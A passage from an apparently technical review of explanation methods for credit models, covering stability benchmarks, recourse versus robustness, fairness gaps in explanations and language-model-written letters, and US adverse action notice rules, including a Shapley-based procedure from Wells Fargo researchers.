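The slopes look about twelve times as stable as the contributions on the first two scores only because the slopes are smaller numbers. Percentage changes remove this effect, and the contributions then look slightly more stable.

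Another reason Agarwal and colleagues proposed RRS and ROS is that dividing by the change in the input assumes that the model treats similar people similarly, which it may not. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points and made slightly altered copies of some. The network put every copy in the same class as its original, but its internal representation of some copies was closer to that of the other class. Faithful explanations for these copies should differ from those for their originals. RIS penalises the difference, while RRS divides it by the large change in the representation and so penalises it less. ROS is a substitute for when people outside the company cannot see the model's internals.

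ROS has its own weakness: it can penalise correct explanations when two applicants get the same score for different reasons. If the credit applicant's utilisation rises from 0.2 to 0.25 and inquiries fall from 1.5 to 1.4375, the contributions correctly change to 0.25, 1.15 and 1.0. The log-odds stay at 2.4, so ROS divides by zero (in practice, by a tiny minimum value). The slopes of a logistic regression change only when its output does, so they avoid this penalty.

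### Two benchmarks disagree about LIME

The table gives OpenXAI's stability scores for the logistic regression on German Credit. They are logarithms, apparently natural ones, so each extra point means about 2.7 times as much instability.

| Explainer | Log RIS | Log ROS | Uses random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.78 | −1.20 | No |
| Plain gradient | −0.01 | −0.21 | No |
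| Gradient x Input | 0.47 | 3.10 | No |
| SmoothGrad | 8.87 | 10.71 | Yes |
| LIME | 9.59 | 11.34 | Yes |
| SHAP | 10.01 | 13.88 | Yes |
| Random control | 12.84 | 14.78 | Yes |

Gradient x Input does much worse on ROS than on RIS, as expected of a method that returns contributions. The large gap in RIS is between the methods that use random sampling and those that don't. Agarwal and colleagues made the copies by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to features scaled from 0 to 1. If incomes run from 0 to $1 million, the typical change is about $10. Changes this small barely affect a logistic regression's slopes and contributions, so almost all the change in the LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad explanations must come from their random draws. OpenXAI's RIS therefore mostly measures variation between runs for these three methods and the response to a different input for the others.

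The tiny noise also inflates the measured variation. Suppose two runs of LIME on the same person differ by 5%. RIS is 5,000 (log 8.5) if the copy differs from the original by 0.001%, but 1.7 (log 0.5) if it differs by 3%. Making the noise ten times smaller would raise LIME's log score by 2.3 and leave the plain gradient's about the same.

Comparing LIME with the random control shows more clearly how much its explanations vary. Two unrelated explanations of equal magnitude typically differ by about 141% of that magnitude. LIME's RIS is about 26 times lower than the control's, so its explanations probably differ by roughly 5%. That is enough to swap two closely ranked reasons, but much less than the difference between random explanations.

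An earlier result supports this reading. Agarwal and colleagues used noise of 0.05, which is 5,000 times larger, in their 2022 experiments on German Credit, COMPAS and Adult, and SmoothGrad was on average the most stable method on RRS and ROS. The 2022 formulas differed slightly because they computed percentage changes feature by feature. But SmoothGrad's drop from first place to the level of LIME and SHAP is what we would expect if the tiny noise had exposed its sampling error.

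The OpenXAI paper and leaderboard give different criteria for the best log RIS score. The paper treats lower values as better, which makes Integrated Gradients the winner. On the leaderboard, values closer to zero are described as better, so the plain gradient wins with −0.01.

Pereira and colleagues judged LIME much more favourably in their comparison of 32 datasets. Among models with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) between 90% and 95%, LIME's average sensitivity on correctly classified cases was 0.18, compared with 0.64 for feature ablation and 1.36 for SHAP. They split the results into 20 groups, separating correct and wrong predictions within ten bands of F1 score, and LIME had the lowest maximum sensitivity in every group. Feature ablation had a lower average sensitivity in half the groups, so LIME is clearly ahead only on maximum sensitivity. But LIME also had the lowest faithfulness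 estimate in 19 of the 20 groups.

| Setting | OpenXAI | Pereira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the copies | 0.00001 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Copies per person | 100 | 20 |
| Divides by the change in the input | Yes | No |
| Samples for LIME | 1,000 | 200 |
| Samples for SHAP | 500 | 200 |
| Width of LIME's neighbourhood | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| Other explainers in the comparison | Four gradient methods | Feature ablation |

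The results conflict less than they seem to. In OpenXAI, LIME does worse than gradient methods, which Pereira and colleagues didn't test, but it also does slightly better than SHAP on German Credit. Pereira and colleagues also used larger noise and didn't divide their scores by its size, so a small sampling error has little effect on them.

LIME may have been both stable and unfaithful because its neighbourhood was narrow, which can leave most samples with almost no weight. Pereira and colleagues fitted LIME's simple model with ridge regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero, most strongly when the data have little weight. If all the coefficients end up near zero, they can't change much from one copy to the next, and they reveal little about the model being explained.

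This account holds only if the sensitivity score isn't divided by the size of the explanation, and the published description doesn't specify whether it is. If it is divided, SHAP's score of 1.36 is close to the 1.41 expected from two unrelated lists, and 200 samples may have been too few.

Small differences in these results mean little. In four of the 20 groups, LIME's mean maximum sensitivity is lower than its mean average sensitivity. That would be impossible if both were calculated from the same copies on the same scale.

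### Explanations that should change

An explainer that gave every applicant the same list of features would get a perfect stability score. The list could be right, since the slopes of the credit model's log-odds are the same for everyone. But three features chosen at random would score just as well if every applicant got the same three, so stability alone is no evidence that an explanation is correct.

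Some models also treat nearly identical people differently. Suppose a lender's decision tree refuses anyone with more than five inquiries, and then refuses anyone else with less than two years of credit history. Two applicants each have one year of history, but one has six inquiries and the other has five. The tree refuses the first because of the inquiries, without checking the history, and the second because of the history. The correct explanations differ, even though the applicants differ by only one inquiry and get the same decision. Comparing only copies with the same decision, as OpenXAI does, wouldn't exclude this case. The applicants may still object to the lender's sharp threshold, but a smoother explanation would hide it.

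This makes poor sensitivity scores hard to interpret for models built from trees, which were two of the three kinds of model in the 32-dataset comparison. Feature ablation with a fixed reference uses no random sampling, yet its highest maximum sensitivity in one group was 72.6. The cause could be a real jump in the model's output, or an original explanation so close to zero that any change looks large.

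An explainer can also add jumps that the model doesn't have. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that, with enough samples, default LIME's explanation depends only on which bins an applicant's values fall into. The explanation stays the same within a bin but can change completely at its edge. In the credit model, if the features are normally distributed, moving an applicant's history just out of the shortest quarter cuts its LIME coefficient by about three quarters, although the log-odds hardly change. Neither OpenXAI nor Pereira and colleagues used bins, so their scores don't reflect this fault.

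### Why advice on what to change cannot always be robust

Many applicants want an explanation to show them how to get a better decision, which researchers call recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that providing recourse can conflict with stability, which means giving similar applicants similar explanations.

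They assume that an applicant with features x can move at most a distance δ, possibly under further constraints, such as that age can't fall. A utility function u measures how much the applicant gains by moving from x to y, and the applicant is satisfied if the gain is at least τ. An attribution φ is recourse sensitive if it points towards a satisfactory y whenever one is within reach:

$$\varphi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some reachable } y \text{ with } u(x,y) \ge \tau$$

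The definition allows the attribution to point in any successful direction, with numbers of any size, and to be anything if no recourse exists. Robustness means that φ is continuous, so a small enough change in the applicant changes the explanation only slightly.

For any δ above zero and any τ, there is a continuous model for which no attribution can be both recourse sensitive and robust. This theorem applies when utility depends only on the model's output before and after the applicant moves. It also requires that some change in output would satisfy an applicant who is not satisfied with the current one, and that the applicant is free to move along a line longer than δ.

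For example, suppose a model has only one feature, x, the length of the loan in standard deviations from the average. The approval score is x², so the model favours unusually short and unusually long loans. The applicant can change x by up to 1 and wants to raise the score by at least 0.25.

1. Above 0.375, only a longer loan raises the score enough, so the attribution must be positive.
2. Below −0.375, only a shorter loan does, so the attribution must be negative.
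3. Between these points, either change works, so the attribution can have either sign but can't be zero.
4. A continuous attribution that goes from negative to positive must be zero somewhere between them, which step 3 rules out.

SmoothGrad, for example, returns 2x for this model. This is continuous, but its value of zero at x = 0 wrongly implies that changing the length of the loan would make no difference. An explanation that gives the nearest successful change avoids this error but is discontinuous, because it jumps from "shorter" to "longer" at x = 0.

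Not every model has this conflict. Fokkema and colleagues also prove that pointing to the nearest approved applicant is both robust and recourse sensitive if the approved applicants form a convex set, meaning that everyone on a straight line between two approved applicants is approved too. This result covers logistic regression as long as applicants can change any feature freely. Adding a single squared feature can bring the conflict back, and Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most neural networks and decision trees.

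The conflict matters only if people use the attributions as advice. Fokkema and colleagues put recourse ahead of robustness when recourse is the aim, and that seems right, since an applicant gains little from stable advice that doesn't work. They also suggest listing all the directions that work. In the example, applicants near zero would learn that either a shorter or a longer loan would help, and the list would change less abruptly from one applicant to the next.

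Stability benchmarks can easily miss these jumps. With noise of 0.00001, almost no test applicant will be close enough to x = 0 for a copy to land on the other side. An explainer can therefore have an excellent average score and still give opposite advice to two very similar people.

### Using a stability score

Repeating an explanation for the same person is the most useful stability test, because any variation is error the lender can reduce. A lender could run LIME or SHAP ten times on each of a few hundred applicants and count how often the reasons it would report differ between runs. If they differ often, it can take more samples or average several runs. If two features still swap ranks, the lender should treat them as tied.

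Once the runs agree, the lender can compare the explanations for similar applicants, using the same random draws for both so that sampling error doesn't obscure the result. If the explanations differ greatly, the lender has reason to check how the model's output responds to the relevant features. If it responds differently for the two applicants, the difference in explanations may be correct, and the lender has found a threshold it might not want. If it responds the same way for both, the explainer probably caused the difference.

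Stability scores are a poor basis for choosing between explainers unless they come with a measure of faithfulness. In the 32-dataset comparison, LIME always scored best on maximum sensitivity but almost always had the lowest faithfulness estimate.

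## Whether explanations serve all groups equally and reveal discrimination

Faithfulness and stability scores are averages over many applicants, so an explainer can score well overall while working well for men and badly for women. This gap can occur even if the model treats both groups alike. An explainer can also describe the model's outputs perfectly for everyone while the model discriminates, so whether its explanations would reveal that discrimination is a separate question.

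*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay et al., 2022) gives a medical example of explanations that serve groups unequally. A diagnostic model relies on irrelevant features, such as the hospital's name. If the explanations reveal this for male patients but list plausible symptoms for female patients, doctors will overrule the model's mistakes about men and accept its mistakes about women. A loan officer deciding when to overrule a credit model could go wrong in the same way.

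### Measuring the gap between groups

If M is a measure of explanation quality and a and b are two groups, the subgroup gap is

$$\text{Gap} = \Big|\underset{x \in a}{\text{mean}}\, M(x) - \underset{x \in b}{\text{mean}}\, M(x)\Big|$$

Dai and colleagues tested whether explanations from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME and MAPLE serve different groups equally. They compared men with women in German Credit and in a dataset of school students, and two racial groups in COMPAS. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden layers, and repeated this on five random splits of the data. They then used a significance test to compare one group's five averages with the other's.

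| Measure of quality | Significant gaps |
|---|---|
| Overlap with the five largest coefficients (logistic regression only) | 2 of 18 |
| Change in the prediction after noise on all but the top five features | 11 of 36 |
| Number of features with an attribution above 0.01 | 11 of 36 |
| Change in the explanation after a small change in the input | 5 of 36 |
| Change in the explanation between runs | 1 of 36 |

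Overall, 18.5% of the 162 comparisons were significant. The share was 33.3% for Integrated Gradients, 29.6% for SHAP and only 3.7% for MAPLE.

Chance alone should produce about five significant results in 162 tests of this kind, so most of these gaps are probably not flukes. But the evidence is weaker than it would be from the same number of independent results. The five splits reuse the same people, so their averages are not independent. Some results also repeat each other. For the logistic regression on German Credit, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all have the same p-value on the noise measure (0.032), probably because all three rank the features by the same coefficients.

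Dai and colleagues conclude that gaps are more likely when the model is complex. That holds for the noise measure, where seven of the 11 significant gaps involved the neural network. Across all the measures, however, by their counts, gaps were significant in 15 of 72 comparisons (21%) for the networks and 15 of 90 (17%) for the logistic regressions. They point out that a gap in the number of features isn't necessarily unfair, because the model may really use more features for one group.

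According to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026), Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) audited LIME-based explanations on datasets from finance, healthcare, university admissions and criminal justice. They found that the fidelity of the explanations differed substantially between protected groups.

Agarwal and colleagues compared men's and women's average PGU for OpenXAI's logistic regressions on German Credit and Adult. PGU is the change in predicted probability when noise is added to the features that an explanation marks as unimportant. Several explainers had a gap between men and women, most notably Gradient x Input and SHAP on Adult. Agarwal and colleagues treat large gaps as evidence of unfairness.

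### What can cause a gap

PGU can differ between groups even if every explanation is correct, because the same noise changes a predicted probability most when the probability is near 50%. In the credit model, history ranks last by slope. Adding noise of 0.1 standard deviations to history changes the probability by an average of 0.010 for an applicant at 50% and 0.003 for the applicant at 92%. If most women were near 50% and most men near 92%, the women's PGU would be about three times as high as the men's.

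Something similar may have happened on Adult. Far fewer women than men in that dataset earn more than $50,000, so a model can usually be more confident about women. Gradient x Input and SHAP also have a PGU of about 0.125 on Adult, compared with 0.065 for the plain gradient. The same percentage difference between men and women would therefore appear about twice as large for these two methods.

Sparse data can also cause a gap in explanation accuracy between groups. If a lender's records contain few older women with high incomes, a neural network has little to constrain its output for them, and the output may bend sharply between the few examples. LIME fits a straight line to that output, so its explanations will be less accurate there. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, consider this one of the main causes of unequal explanations. They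 cite Begley and colleagues (2020) as evidence, but Dai and colleagues describe that work as an extension of SHAP that explains unfair outcomes, so the citation may not support the claim. Mhasawade and colleagues could provide more direct evidence, since they studied how small samples, shifts in the data and model complexity affect gaps in LIME's fidelity.

A third possible cause is that the model is less accurate for one group. This doesn't make the explanations unfaithful, but it can distort the results of a benchmark that uses planted answers. If the model learned the planted rule for men but not for women, correct explanations of women's scores will look wrong.

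Each cause needs its own check:

| Possible cause | Check | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The measure depends on the model's confidence | Compare men and women with the same predicted probability | The gap disappears |
| One group has too few examples | Retrain with equally small samples of both groups | Quality falls for the larger group and the gap narrows |
| The model learned a planted rule less well for one group | Score the explanations against the model's behaviour instead of the rule | The gap disappears |
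| The groups have different feature values | Swap the protected attribute and leave everything else alone | The gap remains |

The random control is an easier first check. If random explanations also score worse for women, at least part of the gap comes from the measure or the model, because a random list can't favour either sex.

### Gender gaps in language models

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, compared explanations of text classifiers for male and female inputs. They tested six explainers on five language models, the largest with about 355 million parameters, using seven measures of faithfulness, complexity and robustness. Of 5,040 runs, 72.4% had a statistically significant gap between male and female inputs, and 54.8% had a gap of at least 0.2 standard deviations.

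These percentages are much higher than Dai and colleagues', but many of the runs used an unusual task. Two of the four datasets consist of sentence pairs that differ only in words such as "he" and "she", and the model has to identify the gender. Comparing male with female sentences therefore means comparing the model's two possible answers.

To rule out biased training data as the cause, Dhaini and colleagues trained two of the models from scratch on these balanced pairs. More than 80% of the runs still had a significant gap, and they conclude that the explainers contribute to the problem. But a model trained on balanced data can still treat the genders differently. For example, it can learn to detect male words and call every other sentence female. Removing "he" would then lower its confidence, but removing "she" would not, so no explanation of a female sentence could score well on comprehensiveness.

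Dhaini and colleagues also found that the faithfulness gaps for a given model often favoured the same gender whichever explainer they used, which suggests that the model largely determines which group scores better. There is stronger evidence that the explainer contributes to gaps in complexity, meaning how many words an explanation highlights or how concentrated its attributions are. On the largest model, LIME and SHAP almost always had such a gap, while the gradient methods rarely did.

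The most relevant dataset for criminal justice is COMPAS, which Dhaini and colleagues turned into short texts listing each defendant's record and characteristics. There was a significant gap between men and women on comprehensiveness and sufficiency in 63% of the runs. The men and women in this dataset have different criminal records, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of a fault in the explainer.

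### When a language model writes the explanation

Few applicants can make sense of a list of SHAP values, so some researchers have language models turn it into a letter. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested whether this step introduces differences between groups. They trained random forests on German Credit, a survey of Saudi employees, and two education datasets, leaving the protected attributes out of the models. From each dataset they took 100 people who got an unfavourable prediction, and gave five language models each person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP values. For each person, each language model wrote one explanation with the protected attributes disclosed, one with them withheld, and others with one attribute swapped for a false value.

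The swap shows whether a gap comes from the protected attribute or from the rest of the person's record:

| Language model and dataset | What differed | Result by group | After swapping only the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Saudi employees | Correct direction for the most important feature | 34% at ages 21 to 30, 67% for older employees | 32% for the younger employees labelled as older |
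| Claude Sonnet 4.6, law school applicants | Includes a statement that protected attributes played no role | 38% of non-white applicants, 12% of white applicants | 10% for the non-white applicants labelled as white |
| GPT-4.1, school students | Tone, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) | 0.37 for boys, 0.44 for girls | 0.36 for the girls labelled as boys |

The age gap came from the employees' records. According to SHAP, one to five years of work experience counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini's explanations stated the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because the model treated more experience as better. Younger employees and women more often had one to five years, so they got more of the wrong explanations. The model made the same mistake whatever age or sex it was given, and hiding these attributes would not correct it.

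Similarly, in lending, GPT-4o mini put the checking account first for German Credit applicants regardless of where SHAP ranked it. The account was the most important feature for 57% of the men but only 38% of the women, so the letters named the right top feature for 90% of men and 65% of women.

The protected attribute itself caused the other two gaps in the table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often told non-white law school applicants that their race had played no role. The explanations were limited to 250 words, so this disclaimer left less room for the applicant's own case. Explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the model was given their race and 28.0% when it wasn't.

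GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the study, had no significant gaps in faithfulness between groups. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore expect such gaps to shrink as language models improve. Gaps in tone and coverage may last longer, since they also occurred in the expensive models. Only an expensive model with withheld attributes had no significant gap between groups. With 100 people per dataset, the study could still have missed small gaps.

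Veldanda had five language models explain hiring, credit, medical triage and legal risk decisions about people who differed only in a characteristic such as sex, race or religion, usually signalled by a name. Across about 400 pairs, the explanations differed significantly on all eight measures, including length and tone. This is weak evidence of bias, because Veldanda tested whether the absolute difference was above zero, and two texts about different people almost always differ a little, even if both people belong to the same group. Veldanda did not include a control that swapped two names from the same group. When Veldanda kept the direction of the differences, none of the reported differences by race was significant, but explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men.

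Explanations can score equally for faithfulness and tone across groups and still be less useful to one group. Popoola and Sheppard give the example of advice that is correct for everyone but harder for one group to follow. They also argue that every group should be equally able to understand and contest its explanations, but they find no existing metric for this.

### Why a zero attribution does not rule out discrimination

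Even if an explainer is perfectly accurate for every group, an auditor cannot clear a model of discrimination just because the attribution to race or sex is zero, since another feature may carry the same information.

Take a model with a single feature, whether the applicant lives in the north of a city:

log-odds of default = 2 × north − 1

The lender refuses anyone whose log-odds are above 0, which means everyone in the north. Applicants are split equally between groups A and B, and 80% of group A live in the north, compared with 20% of group B. The lender therefore refuses 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Yet the usual version of SHAP attributes exactly 0 to group membership, because changing an applicant's group never changes the score.

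The other version of SHAP, which fills in unknown features from similar people, attributes +0.3 to membership of group A and −0.3 to membership of group B. Learning that someone belongs to group A raises the expected log-odds from 0 to 0.6 if the address is still unknown, but doesn't change them if the address is known. The Shapley value is the average of these two changes. An auditor who saw +0.3 might wrongly conclude that the model uses group membership directly.

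*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which both versions give zero. A model's score equals its only feature, which takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. The protected attribute is the square of that feature, so one group has scores of −1 and 1 and the other has scores of −2 and 2. The expected score is 0 for both groups, so knowing the group doesn't change it and the attribution is zero. But if the lender refuses everyone who scores above 1.5, it refuses half of the second group and nobody in the first.

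Lenders often leave protected attributes out of their models, so there may be no attribution for them. The reasons that US creditors must give are meant partly to discourage discrimination, but a letter that lists "area of residence" reveals little about discrimination to someone who doesn't know who lives there. Attributions also can't settle whether the lender may legally use the area.

Contributions can still help an auditor find the source of unequal refusals. In the example, living in the north or south contributes an average of +0.6 to the log-odds in group A and −0.6 in group B. This accounts for the whole difference in average scores. The auditor should first count refusals in each group, which requires no explainer, and then use the contributions to see which features account for the difference.

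### Testing for equal treatment

Mougan and colleagues extend this idea from averages to whole distributions. They say that a model gives two groups equal treatment if its SHAP contributions are distributed in the same way for both. Their test works as follows:

1. Train the model on one third of the data, or take a model that a lender already uses.
2. Compute the contributions for another third, leaving out the protected attribute, and train a second model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from them.
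3. Give the inspector pairs of people from the last third, one from each group, and measure how often it tells correctly which is which.

A score of 0.5 means the inspector does no better than guessing. In the north-south example, the score would be 0.80, counting ties as half.

If a model treats groups equally in this sense, its scores are also distributed equally across them, because each person's contributions add up to their score minus a constant. But equal score distributions don't imply equal treatment. Suppose income adds 1 to every woman's log-odds and credit history subtracts 1, while for men the effects are reversed. Everyone has the same score, so refusal rates are equal, but the inspector could always tell men from women by their contributions.

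Mougan and colleagues created artificial data in which one of three features correlated with the protected attribute. When that feature also affected the outcome, the inspector's score rose with the correlation. When it didn't, the score stayed near 0.5, although inspectors given the raw features still flagged a problem. The test is therefore unaffected by group differences that the model doesn't use.

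They also compared pairs of racial groups in US census data, using a model that predicts income. The inspector distinguished the groups better from the contributions than a similar inspector did from the predictions alone. Education was a major source of the difference, and weekly working hours mattered less. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, reports scores of 0.55 to 0.70 for a model that predicts employment and 0.55 to 0.80 for one that predicts whether people have moved home, depending on the groups compared.

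"Unequal treatment" is a strong name for what the test finds, because a linear model can fail the test while applying the same formula to everyone. The inspector can distinguish two groups whenever they differ in a feature that the linear model uses. If women have shorter credit histories than men, for example, a model that uses credit history will fail. Some people would call that discrimination, while others would say that the model treats people with the same credit history the same way.

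Popoola and Sheppard propose a definition that compares only people who are alike in the features relevant to the decision:

$$P\big(e(x) \mid x_{\text{relevant}}, a\big) = P\big(e(x) \mid x_{\text{relevant}}, b\big)$$

Here e(x) is the explanation, and a and b are the groups. The definition requires explanations to have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same relevant features. A difference in credit histories therefore doesn't count against the model if credit history is relevant. But the auditor has to judge which features are relevant, because the data don't determine this. In the north-south example, the model passes if the area counts as relevant and fails if it counts as a stand-in for group membership. The definition is useful because it makes that judgement explicit.

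An inspector can also miss real differences. Mougan and colleagues mostly used logistic regression as the inspector because it shows which features drive the result. In their example, where one group has scores of −1 and 1 and the other has scores of −2 and 2, a logistic regression would do no better than guessing because the groups have the same average contribution. A more flexible inspector would separate them easily. A score near 0.5 is therefore good evidence of equal treatment only if several kinds of inspector produce it.

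Small groups cause further errors. Ferrara warns that standard fairness measures often raise false alarms when auditors divide people by several attributes at once, such as race, sex and age, and that fixed thresholds can miss real differences in larger groups. Subgroup gaps have the same problem. In German Credit's small test set, an average for older women could depend on a handful of applicants. Auditors should report the uncertainty of each gap and the smallest gap they could detect with the data.

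### Whether people notice an unfair model

Even if the attributions contain evidence of discrimination, someone has to recognise it, and Dai and colleagues cite several studies that give reason to doubt that people will. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether misleading explanations could persuade domain experts to deploy a racially biased model, and found that explanations which misstate the importance of race or sex can make an unfair model look fair. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes, possibly by giving them too much information to take in. The experiment with clinicians and a biased model also supports this doubt.

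Explanations may still help in some cases. If a model uses sex directly and an accurate explanation lists it, the reader only has to notice it. If the model uses a postcode, the reader also has to know how postcodes relate to race and judge whether the lender has a good reason to use them. An explanation of one applicant's score contains neither piece of information, so an auditor needs data on many applicants.

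Slack and colleagues also showed in 2020 that someone can build a model so that common explainers hide its reliance on a protected attribute.

Researchers have often claimed more for explanations than this evidence supports. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck et al., 2024) identified seven typical claims in 175 articles about how explainable AI can benefit fairness. The claims were often vague, lacked a stated standard of fairness or went beyond what explanation methods can do.

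## Whether the tests fit the reasons lenders must give

An adverse action notice is a local explanation that US law requires. It must meet a legal standard of accuracy, so we can ask whether any benchmark measures what that standard requires.

### What a notice has to contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B, which implements it, require creditors to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. The duty also covers certain unfavourable changes to existing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of the regulation. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a creditor that uses a scoring system has to follow these rules:

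- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- The creditor may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

The creditor must disclose the actual reason even if an applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, as in the CFPB's example of a car's age. For these notices, that largely settles the dispute over whether an explanation should be true to the model or to the data, in favor of the model. A suppressor variable predicts nothing by itself, but if the model scored it and it was a principal reason for the refusal, the notice has to name it. An explainer that met Haufe and colleagues' minimum requirement would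 leave it out. Conversely, the version of SHAP that fills in unknown features from similar people can wrongly give importance to a feature the model never uses.

The official interpretation doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, but it gives two examples. A creditor can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of either applicants who only just passed or all applicants. Any method with substantially similar results is also acceptable.

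Both examples describe contributions. In the three-feature credit model, a factor's score is its term in the formula, so a comparison with all applicants gives the contributions measured from the average applicant. A notice with two reasons would then name inquiries and history. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 25%, a log-odds of about −1.1. The approved applicant from the earlier example (utilisation −1.5, inquiries 0.5, average history) is almost exactly at that threshold. If applicants who only just pass have those values on average, a notice based on the other method would name utilisation and history, and both notices would be acceptable.

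A lender that took its reasons from the slopes would cite utilisation and inquiries to every refused applicant, which matches neither notice. OpenXAI's agreement scores treat those slopes as the correct answer, so they are the wrong scores for choosing an explainer for a lender's notices.

An explainer can't always supply the reasons a lender must give. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a middle range where the officer decides, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review. When a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name it. A separate law requires lenders to disclose the key factors that lowered a credit score they used, but doing so doesn't satisfy the duty to explain the lender's own decision.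 Running SHAP on a credit bureau's score would therefore explain the bureau's model rather than the lender's decision.

### The law in late 2026

Two recent changes make the rules look weaker than they are. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew this circular, a later one on the same subject, and dozens of other documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final. The bureau cited a general policy against issuing guidance, and its withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), did not question the documents' conclusions.

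The circulars had only explained a duty that comes from the statute and the regulation. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the statute and the official interpretation remain in force, so a lender that uses a neural network must still give accurate reasons.

The second change is a rule the bureau published in April 2026, which removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice that looks neutral could count as discrimination if it harmed a protected group disproportionately. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress. The rule kept the notice duty and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected attribute. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether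 courts will accept the bureau's reading of the act.

The new rule limits what a notice can achieve. If a lender refuses everyone in the north of a city, and therefore refuses many more people from one group than from the other, a notice that gives "area of residence" as the reason is accurate. But under the rule the bureau will no longer use statistical evidence of unequal effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The notice can still discourage a lender from using race or sex directly, provided that the explainer would reveal it.

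### The Wells Fargo procedure

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo have published a way to choose the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, compare the refused applicant with one approved profile:

1. Put strongly correlated features into groups, such as all the measures of late payment. Each group is one factor that the lender can describe to an applicant.
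2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Compute each factor's Shapley value for the difference in log-odds between the two, switching whole factors from the reference's values to the applicant's.
4. Report the factors with the largest contributions.

This method, called Baseline Shapley, needs no background sample of other people. With five factors, it requires only 32 runs of the model, so a lender can compute the contributions exactly and always get the same reasons for the same person. That removes the variation between runs that Hwang and colleagues found in SHAP. With twenty factors, it takes about a million runs, which Nair and colleagues still consider manageable. They reject LIME for this purpose because a straight line fitted around the applicant can be badly wrong at a distant approved profile.

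They demonstrate the procedure on 50,000 simulated credit card customers with ten features. They took each feature's distribution from credit bureau data but invented the correlations between features and the rule for who defaults. Their model is a neural network constrained so that, for example, more missed payments can never lower the predicted risk. The constraint did not make it less accurate. On test data, it ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 79.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for an unconstrained network.

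The lender in the demonstration refuses anyone with a default risk above 25%. The reference takes the 75th percentile of each feature and has a risk of 1.6%. The two refused applicants have risks of 29.4% and 85.8%. The table gives each factor's contribution, computed either for its whole group of features at once or by adding up the contributions of the separate features.

| Factor | Applicant at 29.4%: grouped | Added up | Applicant at 85.8%: grouped | Added up |
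|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 | 1.928 | 1.785 | 1.565 |
| Late payments | 0 | 0 | 4.476 | 4.546 |
| Inquiries | 1.173 | 1.196 | 0 | 0 |
| Balances | 0.126 | 0.104 | −0.328 | −0.173 |
| Utilisation | 0.018 | 0.013 | −0.018 | −0.025 |

The first applicant's notice would name credit history and inquiries, and the second applicant's would name late payments and credit history. If the features were not grouped, the second applicant's two largest contributions would both be measures of late payment (1.850 and 1.712), and a notice with two reasons would omit credit history.

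The grouped and added-up columns differ because grouping reduces the number of orders in which features can switch. Credit history's contribution for the second applicant rises by 0.22, even though its group contains only one feature. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns lenders that they generally can't obtain the group values by adding up the feature values that SHAP software returns. In the Wells Fargo example the main reasons stay in the same order, but two factors with similar contributions could swap places.

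Grouping also leaves the lender to decide which reason to give. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out that a large contribution from "revolving credit" could come from high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. An applicant whose limit the bureau had recorded wrongly would need to know which of these it was.

Nair and colleagues would also restrict the kinds of model a lender can use. They argue that tree-based models, whose output changes in steps, can't be explained sensibly, because two people on either side of a step get different decisions however similar they are. That is a reasonable objection to such models, but a lender using one can still give accurate reasons for its decisions, as the notice duty requires.

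The demonstration illustrates the procedure but doesn't test how well it works. It covers two applicants and one model, and Nair and colleagues don't compare the chosen reasons with those of another method.

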